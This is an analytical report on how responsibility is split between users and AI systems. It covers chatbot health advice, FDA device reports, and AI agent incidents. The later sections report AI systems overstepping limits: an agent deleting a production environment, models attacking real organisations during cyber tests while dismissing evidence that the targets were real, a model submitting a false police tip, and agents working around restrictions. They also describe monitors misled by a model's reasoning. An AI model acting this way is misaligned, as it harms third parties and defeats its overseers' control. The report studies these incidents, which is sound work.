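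The study also scored the chatbot's list, not what the participants concluded from it. Breda and colleagues attribute the poor results in the Oxford study largely to users who gave incomplete or misleading information. But more of the loss there came after the model had named a relevant condition. An interview doesn't reduce that loss unless the chatbot also explains its answer better.

Patients may also not realise that they are meant to answer a chatbot's questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested several chatbot designs on people with health questions of their own. When the chatbot asked its questions before giving any answer, all ten participants replied to at least some of them. In a later version, which put questions in varying places within long answers, only one participant in ten replied directly. Another took them for "rhetorical questions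 to consider". An investigator who read only the transcripts might conclude that these users had withheld information, when the layout had led them to overlook the questions.

Sayres and colleagues then put the questions in the main column and the answer beside it. The 130 people who compared this version with an ordinary chatbot found it more helpful but had no clear preference for which to use in future. The study measured their satisfaction, not whether they reached the right conclusion.

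There is reason to think that newer designs lose less information at the start of the conversation, but there is no good evidence yet on whether patients then make better decisions. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial that finished in July 2025, compared a language model with ordinary internet search among 6,360 people. Its results could help to settle the question, but the researchers do not appear to have published them.

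### The bromide poisoning

In August 2025 three doctors at the University of Washington published a report on a 60-year-old man who had poisoned himself after consulting ChatGPT. Dolan (2025) recounts in *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT's health advice* that the man arrived at a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon developed hallucinations and paranoia. The cause was bromism, or chronic bromide poisoning. Bromide was once a common sedative, and in the early twentieth century bromism was linked to nearly 10% of psychiatric admissions, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*.

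A man who worried that table salt (sodium chloride) might harm him asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he replaced the salt with sodium bromide he had bought online.

The doctors could not see his conversation with ChatGPT, so they could not know whether he had said he meant to eat the substitute, whether ChatGPT had recommended bromide or only listed it, or whether it had given a warning that he ignored. Who was at fault depends on these details. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so it could be a reasonable answer to a question about chemistry, but it would be a dangerous error by the model if the question was about food.

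When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. The answer included a statement that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The doctors' test shows that the man could have got such an answer, but not that he did, because a chatbot's reply depends on the wording of the question and the earlier messages.

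Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises the New York Post for sensationalising the report with a headline about "dangerous ChatGPT advice". The doctors wrote in their title only that the use of AI had "influenced" the case.

### Whether warnings change what people do

When reporters asked OpenAI about the poisoning, a spokesperson referred them to the company's terms of service, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. Under those terms, OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The terms do not appear beside ChatGPT's answers, so they are unlikely to influence someone who is about to act on one.

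A warning in the answer itself might do more, but studies differ on how often chatbots give one. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found medical disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* found some kind of disclaimer, or advice to see a professional, in 99% of answers. The second study used a broader definition, so both findings may be right if chatbots have mostly stopped saying they are not doctors but still tell people to see one.

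Advice to see a doctor seems to affect at least what people say they will do. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) had 32 people ask simulated voice assistants about medicines, and the assistants gave harmful advice. Participants were much more likely to say they would consult a health professional before acting if the assistant had told them to talk to a physician first. However, they had heard this instruction only moments earlier and were not in pain or waiting for an appointment.

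The same experiment found weaker evidence that people were more willing to follow the harmful advice if the assistant had first repeated their question correctly. This could become a problem with chatbots that interview patients well, because patients may take a chatbot's good questions as a sign that its answer is right.

Making a warning more prominent may achieve little. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages of advice with a disclaimer at the top, at the end or in bold, or with no disclaimer. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much they said it influenced them. But participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even for passages without one, so their ratings are not a reliable measure of its influence. One participant said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and therefore more trustworthy.

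TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that a June 2026 research review found weak and mixed effects from warnings about chatbots' errors. The review distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully and acting differently as a result. Most of the studies it covered measured only how much people relied on the AI.

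Patients may struggle to tell when a chatbot's answer is wrong. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants who did not know who had written each answer rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. A general warning that the chatbot may be wrong does not help patients identify the wrong answers, and they will probably learn to ignore it if it appears on every answer.

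### Whether a patient is an operator

It is usually unfair to describe a patient as an operator who made an error. Uber trained Vasquez and paid her to watch the road, and hospitals employ radiologists for their ability to read scans. Nobody has given the patient a comparable job or explained which symptoms to report. If a doctor failed to ask about an important symptom, few people would blame the patient for not mentioning it.

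The neutral term "use error" fits better, and it directs attention to the chatbot's questions and how it presents its answers, both of which the company can change.

Under ISO 14971's definition, diagnosis by chatbot is at the very least reasonably foreseeable misuse, even if companies say they do not offer their chatbots for that purpose. Anthropic classifies medical diagnosis as a high-risk use in its usage policy, according to The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*. Bean and colleagues cite surveys indicating that one in six American adults consults a chatbot about health at least once a month. OpenAI evidently expects health questions, since it responded to the Oxford study by citing its models' performance on them.

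Chatbots are not to blame for every bad decision that follows a conversation with them. People in the control group, who did not use a language model, also chose the wrong course of action in more than half of their responses. Patients can also recognise some risks for themselves, arguably including the risk of spending three months eating a chemical bought online. How much blame the man in Seattle deserves still depends on what he asked ChatGPT and what it told him.

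## What medical device reports show about errors of use

To learn what goes wrong with AI in ordinary medical practice, rather than in experiments, researchers use the reports that manufacturers and hospitals send to the FDA. Errors of use cause a small share of the reported problems with AI devices, but they involve harm more often than device faults do. Devices with a reported error of use also seem more likely to be recalled. Both findings rest on small numbers, and the labels on the reports are often misleading.

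### Why a count of reports is not a rate

The FDA publishes the reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. The agency receives more than two million a year, according to FDA's *MDR Data Files*. Manufacturers must report any death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. According to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, hospitals and nursing homes are required to report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

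The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using these reports to estimate how often events happen or to compare devices. Many events go unreported, often nobody has verified that the device was at fault, and the database does not record how much people use each device. For example, if one glucose meter has 200 reports from 10 million readings and another has 20 from 100,000, the second has ten times as many reports per reading.

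Even the number of events is uncertain. If a hospital, a distributor, the manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, the database holds four records of it. Manufacturers can also combine many events in one summary report. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study that found 159,503 events in 6,308 summary reports. In 423 of the reports, the manufacturer had wrongly given the number of events as one, which left 11,902 events out of the count.

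TruDi is a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found reports of seven malfunctions and one injury from about three years before the manufacturer added AI. In roughly the four years afterwards, the FDA received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. The system's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi was in use when something went wrong. Integra is right, and surgeons may also have used TruDi far more in the later period. But a rise this large deserves an investigation, which should start with the number of operations in each period.

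### The codes for what went wrong

In each report, the manufacturer classifies the event as a death, injury, malfunction or other. A separate field gives the type of problem, using codes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The codes have 27 top-level categories, from A01 to A27, including A09 for wrong or unexpected output, A11 for computer software, A22 for the interface between the person and the device, and A23 for usage problems. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, describe A23 as covering problems with usage or a failure to use the software as the manufacturer expected.

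The manufacturer usually writes the report and chooses the code. It has some reason to prefer A23, which suggests the customer caused the problem, to A11, which suggests the product did. The categories also overlap. If a nurse types a dose into the wrong box because two boxes look alike, both A22 and A23 fit.

The person filing a report often does not know what happened. For a period of about four months in 2026, openFDA, the FDA's public data service, listed 6,989 reports of a "Use of Device Problem", 9,078 of incorrect settings and 72,988 of an "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem", covering all kinds of devices. Some reports in the last group probably involved errors of use, since a manufacturer can examine a returned device, find nothing wrong with it and never learn what the user did.

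### The glucose monitor reports

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Of these, 275 concerned the Dario, a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. The reports labelled 231 of the Dario events as malfunctions, but many described mistakes by the user. One person had used an expired cartridge of test strips and got a false result. Another realised that the problem was "his own mistake". Babic and colleagues do not say how many of the 231 involved user mistakes.

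The label "malfunction" is misleading partly because the list of event types doesn't include errors of use. When a user makes a mistake and nobody gets hurt, "malfunction" may seem the closest fit. A count of malfunctions will therefore include some monitors that worked properly. The large number of reports about the Dario may not mean it is a worse monitor, because its manufacturer may be more diligent than others about filing them.

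Two of the Dario reports are labeled "death". In one, the caller later clarified that the death was unrelated to the monitor, and in the other, nothing indicated that the monitor had contributed. These look like filing errors, because the FDA wants that label only when the reporter believes the device was or may have been a factor.

Babic and colleagues also object to an "injury" report about HeartFlow, which analyses heart scans. A patient who got a negative result later had serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The company traced the false result to an analyst's mistake, so Babic and colleagues consider the label "injury" inaccurate. This objection is weaker, because the label describes what happened to the patient, and manufacturers' duty to report covers injuries that involve user error. The report is misleading only if someone reads "injury" as a finding that the software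 was at fault.

The reports often omit the details that would explain an error of use. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not specify whether the person reporting it was a health professional. A nurse on a ward and a patient at home are likely to make different mistakes with the same monitor, but with these reports researchers have little chance of telling the two cases apart.

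Other errors never reach the database. Babic and colleagues imagine software that gives a patient's risk of diabetes as log odds, a statistical scale that few doctors use. To turn a score of *x* into a probability, the doctor has to calculate 1 / (1 + e^−*x*). A score of 0.5 means a 62% risk, but a doctor could easily take it for 50%. Because the software has met its specification and the doctor does not notice the error, nobody reports it.

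### How often errors of use involve harm

In 2023, Australian researchers published the first systematic analysis of MAUDE reports on devices that use machine learning. They read 266 reports from January 2015 to October 2021, covering 25 devices, and judged whether the main problem lay in the device or in how people used it.

| Main problem | Reports | Reports in which a patient was harmed |
|---|---|---|
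| Use | 18 (7%) | 10 (56%) |
| Device | 248 (93%) | 33 (13%) |

Use problems were 4.2 times as likely as other problems to involve harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). But 184 of the 266 reports concerned one model of mammography machine, and most of those described mechanical trouble, such as broken parts or a scanner arm that moved by itself. The researchers traced only 25 reports to errors by an algorithm. The analysis therefore mostly compares errors of use with faulty X-ray equipment, so it cannot show whether errors of use are more dangerous than wrong output from AI.

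The reporting rules alone could also produce such a gap. A manufacturer must report a harmless malfunction if a repeat could be serious, but it may never hear of a harmless error of use. Suppose there are 1,000 malfunctions and 1,000 errors of use, 50 of each harm a patient, and manufacturers report every harmful event, 40% of the harmless malfunctions and 4% of the harmless errors of use. The database then holds 430 malfunctions, 12% of them harmful, and 88 errors of use, 57% of them harmful. These shares are close to the real ones, even though both kinds of event in this example are equally likely to harm a patient.

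The individual reports are more informative than the ratio. Five people used a home heart monitor during a heart attack and got the result "normal sinus rhythm". The monitor detects irregular rhythms, but the heart can keep a normal rhythm during an attack. At least one of the five put off seeking help because of the result. The manufacturer attributed all five events to use error because its labelling said that the monitor does not detect heart attacks. But people who own a heart monitor will use it when they have chest pain. These users took a normal result to mean that nothing was wrong, much as the FDA feared doctors were doing with stroke triage software.

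Another report describes a slip in Reason's sense. Someone working from home during the pandemic was planning a patient's radiotherapy on a laptop with a small screen and apparently moved the target area with an accidental click. The people who reviewed and approved the plan did not notice, and the patient received the first treatment in the wrong place. The report mentions no ill effects.

### Recalls and usage problems

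Ren and colleagues examined whether some kinds of problem make a recall more likely. They studied 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. For each device, they recorded which problem codes applied to its MAUDE reports or to its field safety notices, which manufacturers use to tell European customers about corrective action.

| Problem on record | Devices | Recalled |
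|---|---|---|
| Usage (A23) | 31 | 12 (39%) |
| Output (A09) | 26 | 10 (38%) |
| Computer software (A11) | 38 | 11 (29%) |
| Human-device interface (A22) | 7 | 4 (57%) |
| Insufficient information (A26) | 18 | 9 (50%) |

Manufacturers recalled only 31 of the 872 devices with no usage problem on record, or 3.6%. Recalls were about 11 times as common among devices with a usage problem. However, in each of the 20 problem categories that Ren and colleagues could analyse, recalls were more common among devices with that problem on record. Widely used devices probably attract more reports of every kind, and their manufacturers have more chances to find something that needs a recall.

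Ren and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 3.33 for usage problems, after adjusting for other problems and for characteristics such as the type of device. At any given time, a device with a usage problem therefore had about 3.3 times the risk of recall of a similar device without one. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71, so if their model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. An increase in risk is much more likely than not, but its size is very uncertain. Ren and colleagues counted a factor as increasing risk if the probability of an increase was at least 80%, which is a lenient test.

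The uncertainty is even clearer in the predictions. For a typical radiology device with a usage problem in a European notice and no clinical study, the predicted chance of a recall within a year is 49%, with an interval from 10% to 98%.

Ren and colleagues overstate their finding when they write that use-related deviations "most often triggered recalls". They recorded whether a usage problem appeared anywhere in a device's reports or notices, not whether it caused the manufacturer to recall the device. Usage problems were also recorded for only one more recalled device than software problems and two more than output problems.

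They also did not check whether the problem came before the recall. A manufacturer that recalls a device in the United States may send its European customers a notice about the same fault, and the notice would then seem to predict the recall. The events would have been hard to put in order, because nearly 30% of MAUDE reports from September 2019 to December 2022 were late or lacked valid dates (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*).

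The sample also mixes software with hardware. Of the 903 products, 664 were software alone, and manufacturers recalled 14 of them (2.1%). The other 239 combined software with a physical device, and manufacturers recalled 29 of them (12.1%). A usage problem with a scanner may be unrelated to its AI. Ren and colleagues present the result as a sign of the "unique safety challenges of AI systems", but they had no comparison group of devices without AI.

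### Why a manufacturer recalls a product over errors of use

In some recalls, the manufacturer leaves the product in use and corrects it, sometimes only by changing the instructions. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists several such corrections from the autumn of 2026, including one to patient-monitoring software from GE HealthCare. New instructions do not prove that users were making mistakes, because a manufacturer can issue them as a stopgap while it repairs a fault.

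When many hospitals make the same error, the product probably makes that error easy to make, and only the manufacturer can change the product for all of them. If only one hospital keeps making the error, it may need to train its staff.

Two of the recalls that Lin and colleagues collected show how much the remedies can differ. In one, operators could bypass a safety lock after the device had detected smoke. In the other, the labelling lacked some precautionary statements. A better lock can make the unsafe act impossible, whereas a precautionary statement works only if somebody reads and remembers it. A recall therefore shows that the manufacturer or the FDA thought the product could be improved, but not that the improvement will stop the error.

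Slips are probably the easiest errors to design out. Radiotherapy software could lock the target area once the doctor has finished drawing it, and a glucose monitor could reject expired strips if it had a way to read the date. The heart monitor is a harder case because its users misunderstood a correct result. The manufacturer could ask users about chest pain before showing the result, and tell anyone who reports pain to call an ambulance. Some people would still trust a normal reading over the advice.

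The Australian researchers found that manufacturers often closed a case by writing that the device had worked as designed and the user had made an error. A manufacturer of radiotherapy software said the same but added that it would consider changes to prevent similar errors. This response is more useful because other customers will use the same screen and could make the same mistake.

To find out whether such a change works, researchers need to know how often people use the device and how often they make the error, before and after the change. MAUDE cannot provide these numbers. In 2026 the FDA launched a new platform for all its adverse event reports, which will replace MAUDE, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Better search will not provide the numbers either, because nobody collected them. Hospitals are in a better position to count. In November 2026 the nonprofit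 ECRI announced that it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). ECRI's Marcus Schabacker also urged hospitals that buy these devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

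## Misconfigured AI agents: the Amazon outage of December 2025 and later disputes

An AI agent runs commands and changes files itself, so a mistake in setting it up can do damage before anyone has read its output. In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, went down after engineers let an AI coding agent work on it. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent had chosen to delete the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, which is consistent with their account.

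Companies normally limit such damage with permissions and peer review. Permissions determine what an account may do, such as read or delete files, and administrators usually group them into "roles" for people and programs. Peer review requires a second engineer to approve a change before it takes effect. Both matter most on production systems, the ones customers use, because deleting one by mistake cuts customers off.

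### The interruption at AWS

*An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times article, reports that in mid-December 2025 engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers use to explore their AWS costs. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. An environment is roughly the set of servers and settings that a service runs on, so deleting it may leave customers without service until the new one is ready.

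Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers had also not required a second person's approval, though they normally would have. One senior AWS employee described at least two recent outages in which engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

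Amazon published a reply the next day. It attributed the interruption to "a misconfigured role" and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. Only one service had gone down, in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions, and no customers had asked about it. Amazon had already told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In its statement, Amazon did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment, and did not describe Kiro's actions at all. An AWS spokesperson called the event "brief", according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that carried Reuters' report. Thirteen hours is not brief, but the interruption was minor compared with an AWS outage two months earlier, which lasted 15 hours and took many companies' websites and apps offline.

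The accounts conflict more over the other outage. Amazon told the Financial Times that user error was the cause "in both instances", and that the other incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its public statement, Amazon said the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false". These answers are consistent only if Amazon was no longer counting incidents that customers could not see.

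### Testing "user error, not AI error"

Amazon summed up its position as "this was user error, not AI error". One way to test this claim is to ask whether the outage would still have happened if only one factor had been different. If it would not, that factor was a necessary cause.

| Role | Kiro's choice | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | Delete and recreate | Outage, as in December |
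| Correct | Delete and recreate | AWS refuses the command, no outage |
| Too broad | A smaller repair | No outage, and the role stays too broad |
| Correct | A smaller repair | No outage |

Amazon is right about the role. If its permissions had been narrow enough, AWS would have rejected the deletion, and Kiro would have had to try something else or leave the problem to the engineer. This assumes that a correct role would not have allowed deleting the environment, which is a fair reading of Amazon's comment that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

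But a broad role can't cause an outage by itself. If Kiro had chosen a smaller repair, the role would have remained a latent condition, perhaps for years. So if the Financial Times's sources are right about the deletion, Kiro's choice was also a necessary cause. The missing approval was probably another, since a colleague asked to approve deleting a production environment might well have objected. Amazon was justified in calling the outage "user error" but not in adding "not AI error".

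Under this test, too many things count as causes. The outage also would not have happened if Amazon had never built Kiro, or if the original problem had never come up. To show that Kiro made an error, and not just that its choice contributed to the outage, one has to compare the choice with what a competent engineer would have done with the same permissions.

Amazon says, correctly, that an engineer could have caused the same outage by hand, but that does not show how likely an engineer would have been to do it. Deleting and rebuilding is a normal way to repair a test environment. On a production system, a careful engineer would probably look for a less disruptive repair first, or have the replacement running before deleting the original. By that standard Kiro chose badly. However, an engineer might have made the same choice if the environment looked disposable or the team's instructions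 recommended rebuilding it. Amazon has not published its internal postmortem, so outsiders do not know what the original fault was or whether Kiro had any sign that customers were using the system.

How often agents make such choices matters more than this one case. Suppose a company carries out 10,000 repairs a year using roles that grant too much access. If engineers choose a repair that takes down production once in 10,000 times, the company would average one outage a year. If agents do so once in 1,000 times, it would average ten. The company could truthfully blame all ten on access controls, although nine would not have happened if engineers had done the repairs. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

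### Which user, and which error

"User error" suggests that the engineer who used Kiro was at fault, but the engineer may not have set up the role. In many companies an administrator does that, and the engineer may not have known how much the role allowed.

The role also does not fully explain the deletion. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro by default "requests authorisation before taking any action". Permissions determine whether a command will work once the agent issues it, whereas a request for authorisation lets the user stop the agent from issuing it. Either the engineer approved the deletion, or someone had turned the requests off. An engineer who approved it may have stopped reading the requests after a long run of harmless ones, which is automation complacency. Turning the requests off would have been a deliberate decision, perhaps made because they came too often. Better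 permissions would have prevented the outage in either case, but the two cases call for different changes to how Kiro requests authorisation.

Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it had a commercial reason to blame the user. Some of the employees who spoke to the Financial Times weren't neutral either, since they doubted that AI tools were useful for most of their work. They said Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking who did. Such a target could encourage engineers to give AI work they should do themselves, but nobody has shown that it influenced the engineer involved in the December outage.

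### Wrong advice at Meta and on Amazon's shopping site

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta acted on an AI agent's wrong advice and exposed data internally. By the same test, this exposure also had two necessary causes. Correct advice would have prevented it, and so would a check by the engineer that was good enough to reveal the mistake.

At Amazon, a person made a mistake with the role and the agent's action then revealed it, whereas at Meta the agent's faulty output came first and the human error was failing to check it. Narrower permissions for the agent would not have helped at Meta, because the engineer made the change. Meta could have prevented the exposure by having a second person review the change or having the engineer try it on a test system first.

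How much blame the engineer deserves depends on how easy the advice was to check. If the documentation plainly contradicted it, following it was automation bias. If checking would have taken as long as working out the answer from scratch, the engineer was in the same position as a doctor reading a language model's diagnosis. A general instruction to check everything would then defeat the purpose of asking for advice.

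Amazon had a similar problem with its shopping website that month. Fortune (2026) describes four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. One incident involved inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old internal wiki. The faulty advice also had a human cause, because somebody had left the outdated page where the agent could find it. An experienced engineer might have recognised the page as old, but someone who sees only the agent's answer is less likely to notice the problem.

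Amazon again disputed the role of AI, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause was "unrelated to AI", according to a later Fortune article (2026). Internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted the reference to AI before managers met to discuss the outages. The public evidence does not show whether the deletion was a cover-up or the correction of a first guess.

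Amazon gave a better explanation this time than in December, because it said that its own systems had let one engineering team's error do more damage than they should have. Amazon thereby accepted that one team's mistake should not be able to disable a shopping site, and that the company is responsible for limiting the damage. It still did not explain why the team made the mistake. If an agent gave the team wrong advice, that would be part of the reason.

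### Security tests that reached real systems

A larger dispute over configuration began in July 2026. Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can hack, usually by asking it to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network. Irregular, an Israeli security company, builds and runs some of these tests.

On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests with Irregular. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure",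 meaning that people had set up the test wrongly and the models had behaved more or less reasonably given what they had been told. Meta, Google and OpenAI later disclosed incidents from Irregular's tests too, and OpenAI also blamed a misconfigured testing environment.

Irregular accepted much of the blame. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, says that in one test its engineers gave the fictional target a name that turned out to match a real website. It called this "human oversight", meaning that they had overlooked the match, and said internet access had been available by accident. In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the incidents to human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Lahav said the isolation had not been set up as intended and the models had not subverted any safeguards.

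Time pressure is a plausible factor, since Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations. Irregular and its customers created this latent condition together, because the customers decide how soon before a release they send a model for testing.

The open internet connection mattered more than the name Irregular chose. A different name would probably have prevented one of Anthropic's three incidents, but the models in the other two found other real targets. Keeping the test machines offline would have prevented all three. Irregular wrote that the issue came from a single test scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each incident involved a different scenario.

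Irregular has not given outsiders enough information to resolve this. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company declined to say whether the problem had affected other customers. The Record, the news site that published the article, later noted that Irregular's August account did not give a total number of incidents.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

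On 9 September Anthropic revised its view. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January, and studied the original three in more depth. It still believed that none of them would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet. But it now also blamed its models for "biased reasoning", because they had dismissed evidence that their targets were real, and for "recklessness" in pursuing the task. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed, because it had based them only on what Claude said it believed.

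Anthropic could test causes better than anyone can with a human operator. It restarted the models partway through the recorded runs, changed the evidence they saw, and compared what they did.

- Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking in most cases when the evidence that it was on the real internet became clearer. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
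- An internal research model had stopped by itself in the original run after realising that its target was real. In most of the reruns it continued, so the good outcome may have been luck.

For Mythos 5, these results count strongly against the July explanation. If a false belief about the simulation had been the main reason for the attack, weakening that belief should have made more difference. For Opus 4.7, the results suggest that clearer instructions would have helped. Anthropic's staff had told the models to find the hidden information but had not said which systems the models were allowed to attack. This was a human error separate from Irregular's.

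Lahav's contrast between a configuration error and models that subvert safeguards therefore has the same fault as Amazon's "user error, not AI error". Lahav is right that the models did not have to break through any isolation, because the connection was open. But the open connection did not force them to attack whatever they could reach, and Irregular itself says the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs.

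The companies' interests also affect how much weight their explanations deserve. Blaming a configuration error reassures everyone involved, because a company can fix one quickly. Lahav said Irregular had done so the same day. Anthropic had more to lose by blaming its own models, so its September account is more credible than its July one, although Anthropic also uses that account to argue for pacing the development of advanced AI.

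### When nobody left the internet on by mistake

Misconfiguration cannot explain why Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, because staff had switched on internet access deliberately. The model did so in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The decision to connect the test to the internet is still open to question, and AISI no longer does so as standard. The nine runs do not show how the model would behave in ordinary use, because AISI had asked it to hack and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

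On 9 October Anthropic reported further events, from other tests and from its own staff's use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes them as much less severe than the hacking incidents, with minimal effects. Most were cases of what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. These events are separate from the ones Irregular described, so they do not contradict its account, but they make it harder to believe that configuring these models correctly is enough.

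People also contributed to some of these events. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) explains that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anyone who runs an agent on random live pages should expect some to contain forms that reach real people. The model should not have submitted the form, but Anthropic could have had it practise on copies of the pages.

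### Safeguards and the evidence for them

After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems and trained its staff. It has published no figures on whether outages became rarer. The failures on its shopping site three months later are weak evidence against the new rules, because the site is a separate business from AWS and may not have been subject to them. Fortune reports that Amazon also added more human review there.

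Unlike review, narrow permissions work even when nobody is paying attention. A role that cannot delete a production environment will block the command whether it comes from an agent, a tired engineer or an intruder. But an agent with few permissions often has to stop and ask, so engineers are tempted to give it more. Reviewers, like other people who monitor automation, can become complacent, particularly if agents produce many more changes and nearly all are fine. Requiring review only for changes that are hard to undo would limit how many they have to check.

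According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, software now watches for models that probe the limits of a test or unexpectedly gain internet access. When it detects this, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also found further misconfigurations in its own test environments. Models had used some of them, but none of these cases compromised an outside system. Such errors are evidently common enough that a company should plan for them instead of relying on getting every setting right.

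Anthropic then checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three main incidents.

| Safeguard | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| New real-time blocking for tests | Catches the behaviour reliably |
| Hacking filters in Claude Fable 5, a public model | Would have blocked all three |
| Filters for Claude's automatic mode in coding tools | Would have blocked two |
| New after-the-fact monitors that read the model's reasoning | Would have caught two |

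The monitors that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A human reviewer who read only the model's explanation might have made the same mistake.

These results are encouraging but limited. Anthropic already knew what the incidents looked like when it built the new safeguards, and its summary does not say how often the safeguards would interrupt harmless work. Irregular points out that hacking tests are full of activity that looks like an attack by design, and that fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations led to an incident. Anthropic's own search of about 481 million transcripts shows the scale of the problem. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, and a second scan, by Claude, found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious.

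Monitoring during a test has limited the damage at least once. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers during tests of OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, AISI stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. During the incidents at Irregular, nobody was watching the logs, and Anthropic found the earliest incident about seven months after it happened.

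## How incident schemes record human error

Amazon called its December 2025 outage "user error, not AI error". Under some incident-reporting schemes, a label like that can determine whether a company has to report an event, while under others it only affects how people classify the event afterwards. Because schemes have different criteria for opening a record and for coding causes, the same crash can be recorded as an AI failure in one database and as a driver's mistake in another.

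### What starts a record

| Scheme | What it covers | Who must report | Errors by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition | Harm from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system | Nobody | Included |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm from an incident or malfunction of a high-risk system | The provider | Included only if foreseeable, under draft guidance |
| FDA device rule | Deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, and some malfunctions | Manufacturers, and hospitals for deaths and injuries | Included by name |
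| NHTSA crash order | Serious crashes with automation in use shortly beforehand | Manufacturers | Irrelevant |

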